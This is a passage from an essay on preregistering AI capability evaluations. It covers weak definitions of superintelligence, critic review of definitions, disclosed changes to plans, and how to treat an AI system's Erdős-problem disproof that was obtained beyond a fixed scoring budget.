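Preregistration stops a company from changing its definition of superintelligence later, but doesn't make the definition a good one. For example, a company could define superintelligence as beating the median adult at mental arithmetic, follow all eleven steps and pass.

A partial remedy is to borrow from registered reports, whose reviewers can object to a bad plan before anyone has results to defend. The company could ask its critics to review the definition and state in advance whether a system that met it would change their minds. If they insisted on a different definition, the company could register both and publish both results.

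Sometimes a rule set in advance turns out to be wrong once work is under way. Vaccaro allows researchers to depart from their plan if they disclose and justify the change, and to register decisions that depend on a pilot test, such as switching to harder questions if accuracy exceeds 90 percent. Epoch AI maintains a set of open mathematics problems, and on 16 September 2026 it changed how it treats those that people and AI solve together. It published the date of the change, so readers can tell which rule applied to an earlier result.

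Preregistration would do harm if it led researchers to ignore discoveries they hadn't planned for. The Erdős problem that Astra solved for $405 is probably the most historically important of its five. All subsets of {1, 2, 4, 8} have different sums. Erdős asked in 1931 whether the largest number in any such set of $n$ positive whole numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$, and later called this "perhaps my first serious problem". Astra proved that no such fraction exists.

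The disproof is as valid at $405 as it would have been at $300, and mathematicians can use it. It doesn't count toward the score, which measures what a model can do within a fixed budget. Vaccaro recommends publishing such findings, labeling them exploratory, and registering a new study to confirm any pattern they suggest. If Astra's extra attempts suggest that a budget of $1,500 would solve more problems, Epoch AI could register that budget and test it on a new set.
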